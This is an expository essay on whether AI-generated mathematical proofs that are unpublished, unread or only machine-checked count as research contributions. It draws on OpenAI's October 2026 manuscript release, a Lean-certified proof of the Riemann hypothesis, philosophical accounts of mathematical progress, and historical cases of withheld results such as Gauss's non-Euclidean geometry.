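# Whether unpublished mathematical proofs by AI count as research contributions

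## What publishing a proof means, and three senses of counting it

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing hundreds of proofs of open mathematical problems. Companies put many of these proofs on websites instead of sending them to journals, often before any mathematician had read them. Other proofs never left the company or chat window in which a model wrote them. Mathematicians disagree about whether these proofs count as research contributions, partly because "published" and "counts" each have several meanings. The disagreement matters outside mathematics because forecasters use these results to judge how good AI has become at research.

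### From theorem to journal paper

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved, and a conjecture is one that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. A proof is a chain of reasoning from axioms and earlier theorems to a new statement. Anyone who accepts the starting points and follows each step must accept the conclusion. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is an example. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime. A reader can check this proof in a minute, but a modern research proof may run to a hundred pages and rest on dozens of earlier papers, most of which its readers take on trust.

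A mathematical paper presents a proof in a form other people can use, with definitions, an account of why the result matters and references to the work it relies on. Hadari and Koberda (2026) write in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that one of them had long regarded a paper as a declaration that an investigation was notable and deserved other people's attention. Readers also took a paper as evidence that its author understood the subject. The two mathematicians concede that this was always a convention, since a person can produce a paper mechanically with little insight, or study an AI-generated proof until they understand it thoroughly. But readers used to be able to presume that an author understood the work, and they can no longer presume this when the text is AI-generated.

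A mathematician with a new proof usually tries it on colleagues first and then in a seminar, where the audience looks for gaps. She writes it up and posts it as a preprint, usually on arXiv, a free online archive started in 1991. Its moderators screen submissions but do not check proofs. Then she sends the paper to a journal, where the editor may first ask an expert for a quick opinion on whether the result is interesting enough to publish. (Either Hadari or Koberda was giving such an opinion in late September 2026 when he began to suspect that an AI had generated the whole paper.) If the opinion is favorable, the editor sends the paper to one or more referees, specialists who read the proof, ask for corrections and recommend for or against publication. Refereeing takes months and sometimes years. After the journal publishes the paper, other authors who use its theorem can cite it instead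 of proving the theorem again.

"Published" has a weak sense and a strong one. A proof is published in the weak sense as soon as anyone can read it in full, on any site. It is published in the strong sense when it appears in a journal after referees have reviewed the paper. A preprint is published only in the weak sense.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, offers a different kind of check. The author states the theorem in Lean's formal notation and writes a proof with every inference made explicit. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step obeys the rules of the logic. A proof that has passed is a Lean certificate. Authors usually draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems already formalized. They can also mark gaps with the word "sorry" while they work, so one quick test of a finished certificate is whether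 any remain. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released Lean proofs for ten long-standing problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported a "sorry" count of zero. The accompanying manuscript ran to 249 pages, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a person needs to read only twelve formal statements to know what the kernel verified, and one file lists them all with the axioms behind each. Someone must still confirm that each formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the problem.

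### Degrees of availability

Output that stays in a private chat is at the bottom of the scale. The argument may be correct, but only one user has seen it, and that user may be unable to judge it. A withheld result, where someone announces a theorem but keeps back the proof, is one step up. Fermat's remark that he had a marvelous proof too large for his margin is the famous case. Readers learn that someone believes the theorem and, if that person is reliable, that a proof is possible. This is useful to know, but it doesn't give them a method.

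Some certificates come without a readable account. The largest example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function takes the value zero. The locations of these zeros govern how regularly the primes are spaced. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had proved it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note and no conventional paper. Hadari and Koberda report that a day later the Mathlib Initiative and the organization that develops Lean certified that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. The theorem is settled and anyone may build on it, but nobody can learn why it is true by reading that much code.

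An unchecked public manuscript in ordinary mathematical prose offers an explanation but may be wrong, whereas a bare certificate establishes correctness without explaining the proof. Neither gives a reader everything the other does, so the scale does not strictly rank them. Manuscripts also vary greatly in usefulness. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) complain in *oai-math-revised* that OpenAI's write-ups of its model's results "can be difficult to understand and can have incomplete citations", and they invite students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them. Such papers are fully public, but many people interested in mathematics still cannot get much out of them.

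A journal paper adds the judgment of referees and a permanent place in the literature. Results that people teach and use rank highest. Euclid's theorem is one example, and most people who rely on it have never read Euclid. By the time a theorem reaches this stage, mathematicians have often found shorter proofs and worked out which of its ideas apply to other problems.

### Unpublished and unchecked are different things

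Some published AI proofs have been checked and others have not, and the same is true of unpublished ones. The word "unpublished" naturally suggests "unchecked" because journals traditionally have a referee check a proof before they publish it.

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 were public and had been checked, but no journal had published them. According to noze, their review status was listed as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed them but human peer review had not begun.

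In February 2026, mathematicians set ten problems from their own research in a challenge called First Proof, to see whether AI systems could solve them with proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) published an internal model's unchecked attempts at all ten, and warned that correctness in such specialized areas is hard to establish without expert review.

The same challenge also included the reverse case, in which specialists stood behind ten answers that no outsider could read. The mathematicians who set the problems had already solved them, and they posted their answers only in encrypted form until 13 February.

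The fourth combination, work that is neither public nor checked, is hard to document, but its rough size is known in one case. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and, in October 2026, released manuscripts on 372 of them. The release does not include the model's work on the other 3,600 or so. Most of those attempts presumably failed, but if one produced a correct proof, nobody outside the company can find or test it.

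"Unpublished" is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof is right. A certificate posted on a code-sharing site without journal review is better protected against logical error than most refereed papers, while a manuscript posted there without a certificate may not have been read by anyone.

### Three senses of counting

Someone who asks whether an AI proof counts may be asking whether it contributes to mathematics by changing what the mathematical community knows, understands or can do. They may be asking about credit, the recognition that goes to whoever is responsible for a contribution. Or they may be asking whether the proof is evidence of ability, meaning that it should change an assessor's estimate of what an AI system can do.

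A proof can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. Hadari and Koberda define mathematical knowledge as the results made available to the mathematical community, together with the arguments and evidence for them. By that definition, a withheld proof adds nothing to knowledge, even if it is correct. It could still be excellent evidence of the AI's ability for people inside the company who have seen it. Volunteers who rewrite OpenAI's manuscripts clearly and repair the citations can add a lot to what mathematicians understand, and they deserve credit for it, but their work provides no new evidence of what the AI can do.

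The paper that made one of the two mathematicians uneasy in September separates credit from ability in a different way. It ended with a disclosure that AI had helped to prepare it. That wording could describe an author who used a model to polish the prose or one who typed a single prompt and then checked the result line by line. The named author gets the credit either way, but an assessor trying to measure AI can learn almost nothing from the paper, because it is unclear which part of the work the model did.

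A proof's value as evidence of ability also depends on facts that the proof does not contain. The planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. *About FrontierMath* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, treats this and similar results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. One success is enough to show that, but working out how often AI succeeds also requires the number of problems attempted, which a finished proof does not include.

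In questions about "AI research progress", the phrase means growth in AI systems' ability to do research, not advances in the field that builds them or the quantity of output. A company that runs last month's model on ten times as many problems will get more theorems, which may benefit mathematics, but the model's ability has not grown. A new model may also be far more capable than the last while its makers release nothing. Proving things is only one part of research. The First Proof problems came ready-made, and the people who set them chose to test only this final, best-specified stage, leaving out choosing questions, framing definitions and building theories.

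### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

One event raises nearly all of these issues. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased internal model, in a public GitHub repository. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they concern 372 problems in fields from geometry to computer science. The manuscripts name "OpenAI", and no human, as their author. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the statement that accompanied the release, OpenAI wrote that an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had advised it on how to share the results.

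There are almost twice as many manuscripts as problems because OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into families, and a family can hold several papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, lists 40 families with 73 papers in theoretical computer science alone. The entries include the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the study of which computations are hard even to approximate, and a proof that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colors.

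*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 10 October 2026) gives the fullest tally. It reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solutions in special cases to another 27% (about 100). The manuscripts on the remaining 37 or so presumably make progress of another kind. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. The rest are mostly general proofs, which settle a statement about every object of some kind. The paper places at least three results at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and counts 90 from a list of the 500 leading open problems, though AI systems drew up that list.

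Unusually, OpenAI said how many problems it had given the model. The number was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The success rate is 9.3% if all 372 families count as successes, and just under 6% if only the claimed full solutions count. Leech and colleagues compare the 9.3% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but that comparison does not show much unless the two sets of problems were about equally hard.

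Most of the results were cheap to produce. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The company put the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to $100 to $1,000 per result. A month earlier, OpenAI had needed a large swarm of agents for a single proof about the equations of fluid flow. But outsiders can inspect the working for very few of the October results, because OpenAI supplied its prompts, and summaries of the model's reasoning, for only ten. Leech and colleagues object that the company presents these compressed summaries as if they were the reasoning itself.

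OpenAI said that it had formalized the main results of 300 out of 719 manuscripts (42%) in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. The total is 719 because three manuscripts were no longer in the release by then. The percentage is a share of manuscripts, not of problems. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), on a French news site, gave a lower count of 162 out of 722 on 8 October. OpenAI adds certificates as it obtains them, so the two counts may reflect different moments, or they may use different units. The figure of 300 is better to use because it comes from OpenAI and agrees with what Leech and colleagues found on 10 October. OpenAI warns in its repository notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

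On 7 October, within a day of their release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. The error broke an argument in one, and the other two depended on a construction from it. Retraction Watch reported this from the repository's change history, where OpenAI records corrections. By 10 October the company had also repaired 14 other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues call repairs on that scale normal for research at the frontier of mathematics, which seems fair. Three withdrawals in four days is still a weak basis for estimating how many errors remain, because few people could have read much of the unchecked material in that time.

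Two results in number theory show how much the manuscripts' status varies. One concerns the zeta function. The zeros whose position was in doubt lie in a vertical strip of width one, and the Riemann hypothesis says they are all on its center line. Before October, nobody had excluded zeros from any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver at the edge. A 199-page manuscript proves that none of these zeros has real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which excludes them from a quarter of the strip. It follows that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted value by at most about *x*^(7/8). The theorem has a Lean certificate, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the zeta function.

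The other result is a negative answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other manuscripts from the same release. Nobody had confirmed any of the three by 10 October, so a reader who wanted to rely on the result then would have had to vouch for all of them.

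Mathematicians have since worked on the collection. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, went through 38 of the 372 families to extract lemmas, constructions and proof techniques that others might reuse, without certifying the proofs they came from. The revision project that Nellore and colleagues announced on 24 October deals with the writing. In November, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* still gave the count from the first days, three withdrawals and fourteen revisions. Those figures and the 42% therefore describe the release as it stood in early October, and the share with certificates should rise as OpenAI adds more. The zeta result has already lost some of its importance because Alpöge and Claude's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which came 45 days after the release, covers everything the October manuscript established about the zeta function. The manuscript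 also treats the Dirichlet *L*-functions, a wider family of related functions that the standard Riemann hypothesis does not cover.

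## What makes a result a contribution to mathematics

OpenAI's October theorem about the zeta function was true before any model proved it. A proof doesn't make its theorem true, so a mathematician who finds one must contribute by changing something else. There are several accounts of what that is, and they were easy to confuse when nearly every new theorem came from a person who understood it and showed it to colleagues. But they lead to different conclusions about whether a proof is a contribution when a machine writes it and nobody reads it.

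### Theorems and understanding

The simplest definition of a contribution, a new true statement together with a proof, is objective but far too broad. Whether a statement is new and whether its proof works don't depend on fashion, and a computer can check the proof if it is formalized. But by this definition, multiplying two 100-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before is a contribution, because the answer is a new theorem with a short proof. A computer can produce millions of such theorems a second that nobody wants.

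The obvious way to fix the simple account is to require that the theorem be interesting. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), the philosopher James Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson call a result interesting when working mathematicians learn something from it that bears on their goals and values. This seems right, but the simple account then loses most of its objectivity, because what counts as a contribution depends on what a community wants to know.

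William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993) that mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that their success depends on whether people can think more clearly and effectively as a result. He thought that counting theorems was a mistake. He also pointed out that the popular picture of mathematics, in which mathematicians begin with some structures and axioms and look for a chain of deductions that settles each question about them, leaves out where the questions come from.

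Thurston's main example was the four-color theorem, that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries have different colors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation, and the proof caused a long controversy. Thurston believed that few of the critics doubted the theorem and that they wanted to understand why it was true. He compared their reaction to that of people who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they have no use for the printout.

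"Understanding" can sound vague, but a small example from the logician Jeremy Avigad makes it more definite. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, then so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². One proof is a line of school algebra:

(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

Anyone can check the identity by multiplying out both sides, but it seems to come from nowhere. The other proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is a square root of −1. Multiplying *a* + *bi* by *a* − *bi* gives *a*² + *b*², which is called the norm of *a* + *bi*. Every sum of two squares is a norm, and the norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the theorem follows.

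Both proofs establish the same theorem, but a reader can do more with the second. For example, replacing *i* with a square root of −2 gives the corresponding theorem for numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*². This fits Avigad's (2026) proposal in *Mathematical Understanding* that a theory of understanding should be a theory of abilities to think and reason mathematically. Someone who counts only theorems would miss this difference and say that whichever proof came later added nothing.

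Thurston's account also has a weakness. People routinely use theorems without understanding the proofs, and they would be worse off without those theorems. If a contribution had to advance understanding, it would be hard to say what a mathematician gains when she learns that a result she needs is true and can continue her work.

### Kitcher's five components

Hadari and Koberda build their account on one by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, which covers both theorems and understanding. Kitcher describes the mathematics of a given period as a practice with five components, (*L*, *S*, *R*, *Q*, *M*). *L* is the language, including its concepts, *S* is the statements that mathematicians accept, *R* is the forms of reasoning they accept, and *Q* is the questions they consider important. *M* is their views about mathematics itself, such as how rigorous a proof must be and what the subject is for.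 For Kitcher, progress is a change from one whole practice to the next, and adding to *S* is only one way to bring it about.

The study of primes shows why the other components matter. In the nineteenth century, Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, which gave number theorists a new object to talk about (*L*) and a way to apply complex analysis to whole numbers (*R*). He also raised the question of where the function's zeros lie (*Q*). In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin proved the prime number theorem, which says roughly how many primes lie below a given number. Their proof added a lot to *S*, but number theorists say that Riemann's ideas made it possible. Avigad remarks that writing down a definition can be a substantial achievement. *M* tends to change more slowly. Hadari and Koberda's examples of such change are the early twentieth-century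 disputes over the foundations of mathematics and the shifts in standards of rigor.

A proof that nobody sees changes none of the five components of mathematical practice. Nobody learns a new concept or technique from it, so the language (*L*) and the accepted reasonings (*R*) stay the same. Mathematicians still regard the theorem as a conjecture, so it doesn't join the accepted statements (*S*), and the question it answers remains among the open questions (*Q*). Nobody has a reason to rethink their metamathematical views (*M*) either.

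The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis changed some parts of the practice more than others. It added the hypothesis to *S* and answered one of the most famous questions in *Q*. It may also change *M*, since mathematicians now have to decide how satisfied they are with a proof that nobody can read. It has added little to *L* or *R* so far. As Hadari and Koberda point out, explaining why the argument works and where its ideas might lead is a further piece of mathematics.

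Hadari and Koberda think that Kitcher's scheme needs a sixth component, *κ*, for the abilities of the people or machines involved, including their memory and computing time, how they reason and communicate, and whether they can form and retain abstractions. They also separate knowledge, which they define by availability, from three other things that mathematicians pursue, including understanding and making sense. Understanding means grasping an organized body of ideas clearly enough to question it. Making sense is slower and larger in scale. It involves fitting whole theories into the rest of mathematics, which often has to change to accommodate them. For example, after János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky discovered hyperbolic geometry, mathematicians had to revise their idea of what a geometry was.

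The remaining activity, figuring out, means finding the concepts and questions that make an investigation possible. Hadari and Koberda's example is a seventeen-page handwritten letter that Robert Langlands sent to André Weil. It laid the foundation for a research program that has produced thousands of pages of mathematics and several Fields Medals. The letter was important for the questions it raised, and it began as private correspondence, so defining a contribution as a new theorem in a journal would exclude it.

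By these standards the October release was lopsided, since most of what it visibly added was to *S*. Hadari and Koberda quote a critic's question, "Where are the conjectures?" They restrict this judgment to the near term and see no reason why AI systems should stop at producing knowledge. OpenAI also built the release around existing problems, so it is weaker evidence of whether the model could pose good questions if asked.

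Failed attempts can change a practice too. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 founded the field now called algebraic topology, but it was full of errors. In one, he wrongly claimed that any three-dimensional space that passes a certain algebraic test must be a sphere. As Weatherall and Wolfson recount, the mistake led him to a counterexample and then to the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians worked on for about a century. The error was fruitful partly because it was published, so others could work on it. Mathematicians can't learn anything, including which approaches to avoid, from the failed attempts that OpenAI left out of its release.

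### The text and its readers

Weatherall and Wolfson take the strictest view of AI proofs, that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution. They argue against the idea that an ordinary proof gets its value from the formal proof that someone could in principle make of it. If that were right, they say, a machine that reliably produced correct proofs would reliably produce something of value. They think the value lies instead in the whole activity of posing questions, refining definitions and working out why things are true. Even if an AI system wrote text that nobody could tell from a mathematician's, they say, the text alone would be "essentially sterile," and the contribution would be what a mathematician made of it.

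Weatherall and Wolfson do not object to software that helps people prove theorems they already care about. They worry about a system that also supplies the definitions and conjectures, for two reasons. First, mathematicians' interests keep changing, and a model trained to predict what some fixed group finds interesting would not change with them. This is a reasonable worry about a model left to itself, but Weatherall and Wolfson accept that people could keep updating it on their interests. Second, they argue that even an updated model would have proved its theorems for the wrong reasons, so the theorems could not play the right part in a social activity. This is harder to accept, because if a reader learns a technique from a proof and uses it on her own problem, the reason the proof was written makes little difference to her mathematics.

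The claim about sterile text is more plausible, but it also applies to human work. An unread paper by a dead mathematician is as sterile as an unread file from a model. Weatherall and Wolfson can accept this, since they think the value of human proofs also lies in the process. The problem is their further claim that a proof no human mathematician could understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing.

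Computer scientists have spent years working out which problems would be hard to approximate if the Unique Games Conjecture were true. OpenAI's release includes a proof of the conjecture with a Lean certificate, so those results no longer need to assume it. Yet hardly anyone had understood any of the release when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about it the next day. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he quotes texts from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she had to ask an OpenAI model to assemble two basic properties of one construction from claims scattered across the text. The theorem was already useful, although the proof had taught people very little. A community can therefore gain knowledge before it gains understanding, and a definition of "contribution" should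 allow for either.

In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI, the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discovery. He is addressing colleagues who want to keep AI away from certain problems so that people can have the experience of solving them. He asks them to imagine cancer researchers turning down a quick cure because they valued the slow process of running experiments. Keeping AI out harms the public, he argues, unless the problems have no value for the wider public, in which case it is awkward to explain why anyone pays for work on them.

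This is a strong argument against reserving problems for people, but the comparison with medicine is less convincing as an account of what mathematical results are worth. A drug can cure a patient who doesn't know how it works, and some mathematics can also be used without being understood. The October release includes a method for multiplying *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*^(9/4) steps, down from about *n*^(2.373), which a programmer could in principle use without knowing why it works. But many theorems have no such use. They matter because of what mathematicians can do with the ideas in the proof, and somebody has to learn those ideas first. Juhász seems to accept this, because he is careful to describe a checkable proof that people can read. He says that such a proof, unlike a yes-or-no answer, makes new techniques available for others to study and generalize.

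His argument also depends on the word "public." He doesn't care whether a person or a machine finds the proof, but he has no reason to value one that stays on a company's server. He agrees with Weatherall and Wolfson about unseen proofs, though he disagrees with them about much else.

Many of the October results answer questions mathematicians had already asked, despite some mathematicians' complaint that nobody asked for all this work. Aaronson lists the results he most wants to study, and several answer questions that he and his colleagues had been asking for decades. In 2007, he and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer with the right source of yes-or-no answers could carry out any quantum operation efficiently. The manuscript's answer is yes, the opposite of what most of these researchers expected. Another question is how much less of its input a quantum algorithm needs to examine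 than a classical randomized one. Aaronson has liked this problem since 1998, when researchers knew only that the largest possible advantage was between a second and a sixth power. The release puts it at almost exactly a fourth power. These questions were in *Q* long before any model worked on them. The complaint makes more sense if it is about pace, since 372 questions were answered on the same day.

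### The argument against unseen proofs

These accounts suggest a short argument about proofs that nobody outside a company or a chat window has read:

1. A contribution changes what the mathematical community has, meaning what it knows, understands or can do.
2. A proof that nobody in the community has seen changes none of this.
3. So a proof that nobody in the community has seen is not yet a contribution.

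The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

In the traditional test case, a mathematician writes a correct proof that settles a famous conjecture, checks it thoroughly, locks it in a drawer and tells nobody. Thurston wrote that even if one person could prove every theorem in a field's path, "they are wasted if nobody else learns them." A reviewer asked Weatherall and Wolfson whether a clear AI proof of a hard conjecture would be worth more than the work of a lone genius who never shares it. They agreed that it would, because mathematics is a group activity.

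If a colleague of the woman with the drawer needs her theorem for a paper, he can't cite it or look it up, and he doesn't know whom to ask. For him it is still an open problem. Someone might reject the first premise by saying that the community's knowledge is just the sum of what its members know, so the community knows the theorem because she does. But that doesn't fit how mathematicians use what they know, and it is more natural to say that she has made a discovery and hasn't yet contributed it.

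The example of the proof left in a drawer does show that the second premise needs care. The mathematician has read her own proof and will probably act on it. Because she knows which way the conjecture goes, she stops looking for counterexamples and steers her students away from dead ends, and some of what she knows reaches her colleagues even if the written proof never does. A correct proof in a chat that the user deletes without reading has no such effect. The second premise is therefore more secure for AI output than for the human case that philosophers usually discuss.

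The premise is about whether others can see the work, not whether it is published. As a graduate student, Thurston found that many things everyone in a field knew had no written source, while some published theorems were generally known to be false. The knowledge was in people's heads and conversations, and the documents only supported it. He later proved a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces and found it hard to pass on because "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community." He sent out course notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and groups around the world ran seminars on them. That was a contribution by any reasonable standard, whether or not a journal had printed it. So the argument doesn't count against OpenAI's manuscripts, which anyone can read.

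It is less clear whether the community "has" a public manuscript that nobody has read. Hadari and Koberda count results as knowledge when they become available, subject to checking and correction, while Thurston would want to know who had learned something. Availability seems enough for a result with a Lean certificate, because people can rely on the theorem immediately. An unchecked manuscript gives them less to rely on. Until somebody confirms the October proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, the community has a promising argument that will take a lot of reading to check.

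#### Whether AI systems can be a community

The second premise might also fail if the community includes machines. Suppose a company runs thousands of agents that share a store of proofs. One agent proves a lemma, others check it, and over several months they build a theory on it that no outsider sees. It would be odd to say the lemma had changed nothing.

Some accounts recognize a contribution only through its effect on people. Thurston playfully defined mathematicians as the humans who advance human understanding of mathematics, and Weatherall and Wolfson say that AI text matters only through the work it stimulates in people. But if understanding is a set of abilities, there is no obvious reason to reserve it for people. Avigad wants to study those abilities in a way that applies equally to students, neural networks and whole communities. Hadari and Koberda propose an experiment with perhaps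 a thousand isolated artificial communities, each developing its own mathematics from different starting points. They are wary of treating a chatbot as a mathematician, partly because one model's conversations with its many users don't form a single intellectual life. A group of agents that retains and reuses results is a better candidate, since it has much of what they include in *κ*.

If such a group has a practice in Kitcher's sense, a private lemma can contribute to that practice, but not to the mathematics that everyone else does. Hadari and Koberda's experiment depends on this distinction, because comparing isolated communities would be pointless if a discovery in one counted as a discovery in all of them. The same distinction would apply to a secretive group of human mathematicians.

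The company might later publish a theorem that depends on the lemma. If it provides a complete Lean certificate, it must include the lemma's proof, because the kernel checks everything the theorem relies on. The lemma is then no longer private. The private proofs could also have a less direct influence if the company trains a new model on them and the model gives outsiders better advice. The community then benefits through the model's help, much as students benefit from notes that their teacher never shows them.

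#### What a potential contribution is worth

The argument concludes only that an unseen proof is not *yet* a contribution, which leaves room for it to have some value already. Hadari and Koberda distinguish concepts a community has formed, concepts it could form within a given time using its present abilities, concepts it might form eventually, and logically possible concepts that its own inquiry would never reach. They are writing about concepts, but the same distinctions work for proofs. The community might have been decades away from the proof before the woman with the drawer found it, but could now have it tomorrow if she changed her mind.

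The value of an unpublished proof depends on whether it is ever published and on how soon someone else would prove the theorem. Thurston thought that when a group is making progress with a certain set of ideas, one member or another will almost certainly prove the theorems those ideas lead to. If a mathematician waits three years to publish and others would have succeeded in five, the community gets two extra years with the theorem, plus anything new in her method. Delay can reduce this benefit considerably when AI systems are solving problems quickly. If OpenAI had held back its October theorem on the zeta function until December, most of it would already have been known.

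A proof that people know about but can't learn from may do harm. Thurston believed that he had helped drive mathematicians away from his first research field, foliation theory, by proving theorems faster than he explained them. The potential value of an unpublished proof is a good reason to release it, but not a reason to count it as a contribution before its release.

### An oracle and a library

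Two other thought experiments consider the opposite case, in which the community has access to far more than it can absorb. Weatherall and Wolfson describe one that Yehuda Rav proposed in 1999, in which an oracle tells mathematicians whether any statement is true or false but never explains why. Rav suggested that this would fulfil the dreams of those who see mathematics as a formal system, but would also end mathematics, because people develop new concepts and methods while searching for proofs.

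If a contribution must be a new truth with a proof, the oracle contributes nothing by answering "true" to the Riemann hypothesis without a proof. On Kitcher's account, the answer could enter *S*, but only after mathematicians had changed *R* to accept the oracle's answers, which they probably would if it had never been wrong. They would also benefit from such answers. Many of Moshkovitz's colleagues doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, and with a reliable "true" they would have known years ago which side to work on.

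The oracle's yes-or-no answers can also be used to find proofs. We could ask whether the Riemann hypothesis has a formal proof of at most a million characters. The oracle has to answer, because this is a precise mathematical statement. If the answer is yes, we can ask whether such a proof exists whose first character comes from the first half of the alphabet, and keep halving until only one character is left. With an alphabet of 128 characters, this takes seven questions. Repeating this for each later character, with the earlier ones fixed, gives the whole proof after about seven million questions. A yes-or-no answer is therefore closer to a proof than Juhász's contrast implies. The procedure can't guarantee a proof that anyone can follow, so the oracle differs from a good paper mostly in lacking an explanation.

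Rav's prediction of doom also looks too strong. Moshkovitz now knows the conjecture is true and has a proof that uses what Aaronson quotes her as calling "alien craziness." She still suspects there may be another proof, based on a construction she finds more natural. Knowing the answer hasn't ended her interest in the problem, although one mathematician's reaction on the first night is not much evidence about a whole profession.

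The other thought experiment comes from *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, a February 2026 essay by Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. The First Proof results prompted him to write it, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Litt imagines that superintelligent AIs have built a library containing every possible proof, which a human mathematician can freely explore.

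A result is available to a community, in the sense that matters for knowledge, only if people have a practical way of finding it. In principle, a very short program could produce something like this library by going through every string of characters in order of length, running the Lean kernel on each one and keeping those that pass. Every theorem that Lean can prove would turn up eventually. But there are more than 10^2,100 strings of 1,000 characters, so nobody could wait for the interesting theorems or find them among the rest, and whoever wrote the program would not have contributed every theorem in mathematics. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are available in this sense because people can list them and sort them by subject. A release a thousand times as large, with poor titles and no index, might not be.

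With a good catalogue, mathematicians could look up a proof of any conjecture. Their main work would be deciding what to look up, inventing the concepts needed to ask for it and explaining what they found. In Kitcher's terms, they would be working mostly on *Q* and *L*. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, wants his colleagues to start thinking this way now. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he objects that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and he would rather they asked what they want to happen.

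Litt has described two possible futures for mathematics. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk at an OpenAI summit, Litt (2026) imagined mathematical progress stalling even though AI had become far better than people at mathematics. He blamed the design of academic institutions and said he was not making a prediction. A month later, in *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) argued that human understanding can deepen even as the production of interesting mathematics depends less on it. Both futures have more than enough proofs, but they differ in whether universities and journals give people reasons to study what the machines produce.

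## Unpublished and secret results in mathematics and cryptography

Mathematicians have left important results unpublished, and governments and companies have deliberately kept others secret. In most of the well-known cases, someone else later found the same result, so we can see how long the community went without it and what it lost because of the delay.

### Results left in drawers

Euclid's geometry assumes that through any point off a line there is exactly one line that never meets the first. In 1824 Carl Friedrich Gauss told a correspondent that denying this assumption led to a strange but consistent geometry, and asked him to keep the letter private. Five years later he told a friend that he feared the outcry if he published. Nikolai Lobachevsky began publishing the same geometry in Russian in 1829, and János Bolyai's version appeared in 1832 as an appendix to his father's textbook.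 Bolyai's father sent it to Gauss, who replied that he could not praise the work without praising himself, because he had reached the same results years before. Bolyai took this badly and published no more mathematics, although he left thousands of pages of manuscript.

Lobachevsky and Bolyai published the theorems of non-Euclidean geometry within a decade of Gauss's letter. Few people read either man until the 1860s, when editors printed Gauss's letters after his death and readers learned that he had taken the idea seriously. Historians disagree about how much of the theory Gauss had worked out, because he did not publish it and his surviving notes are short.

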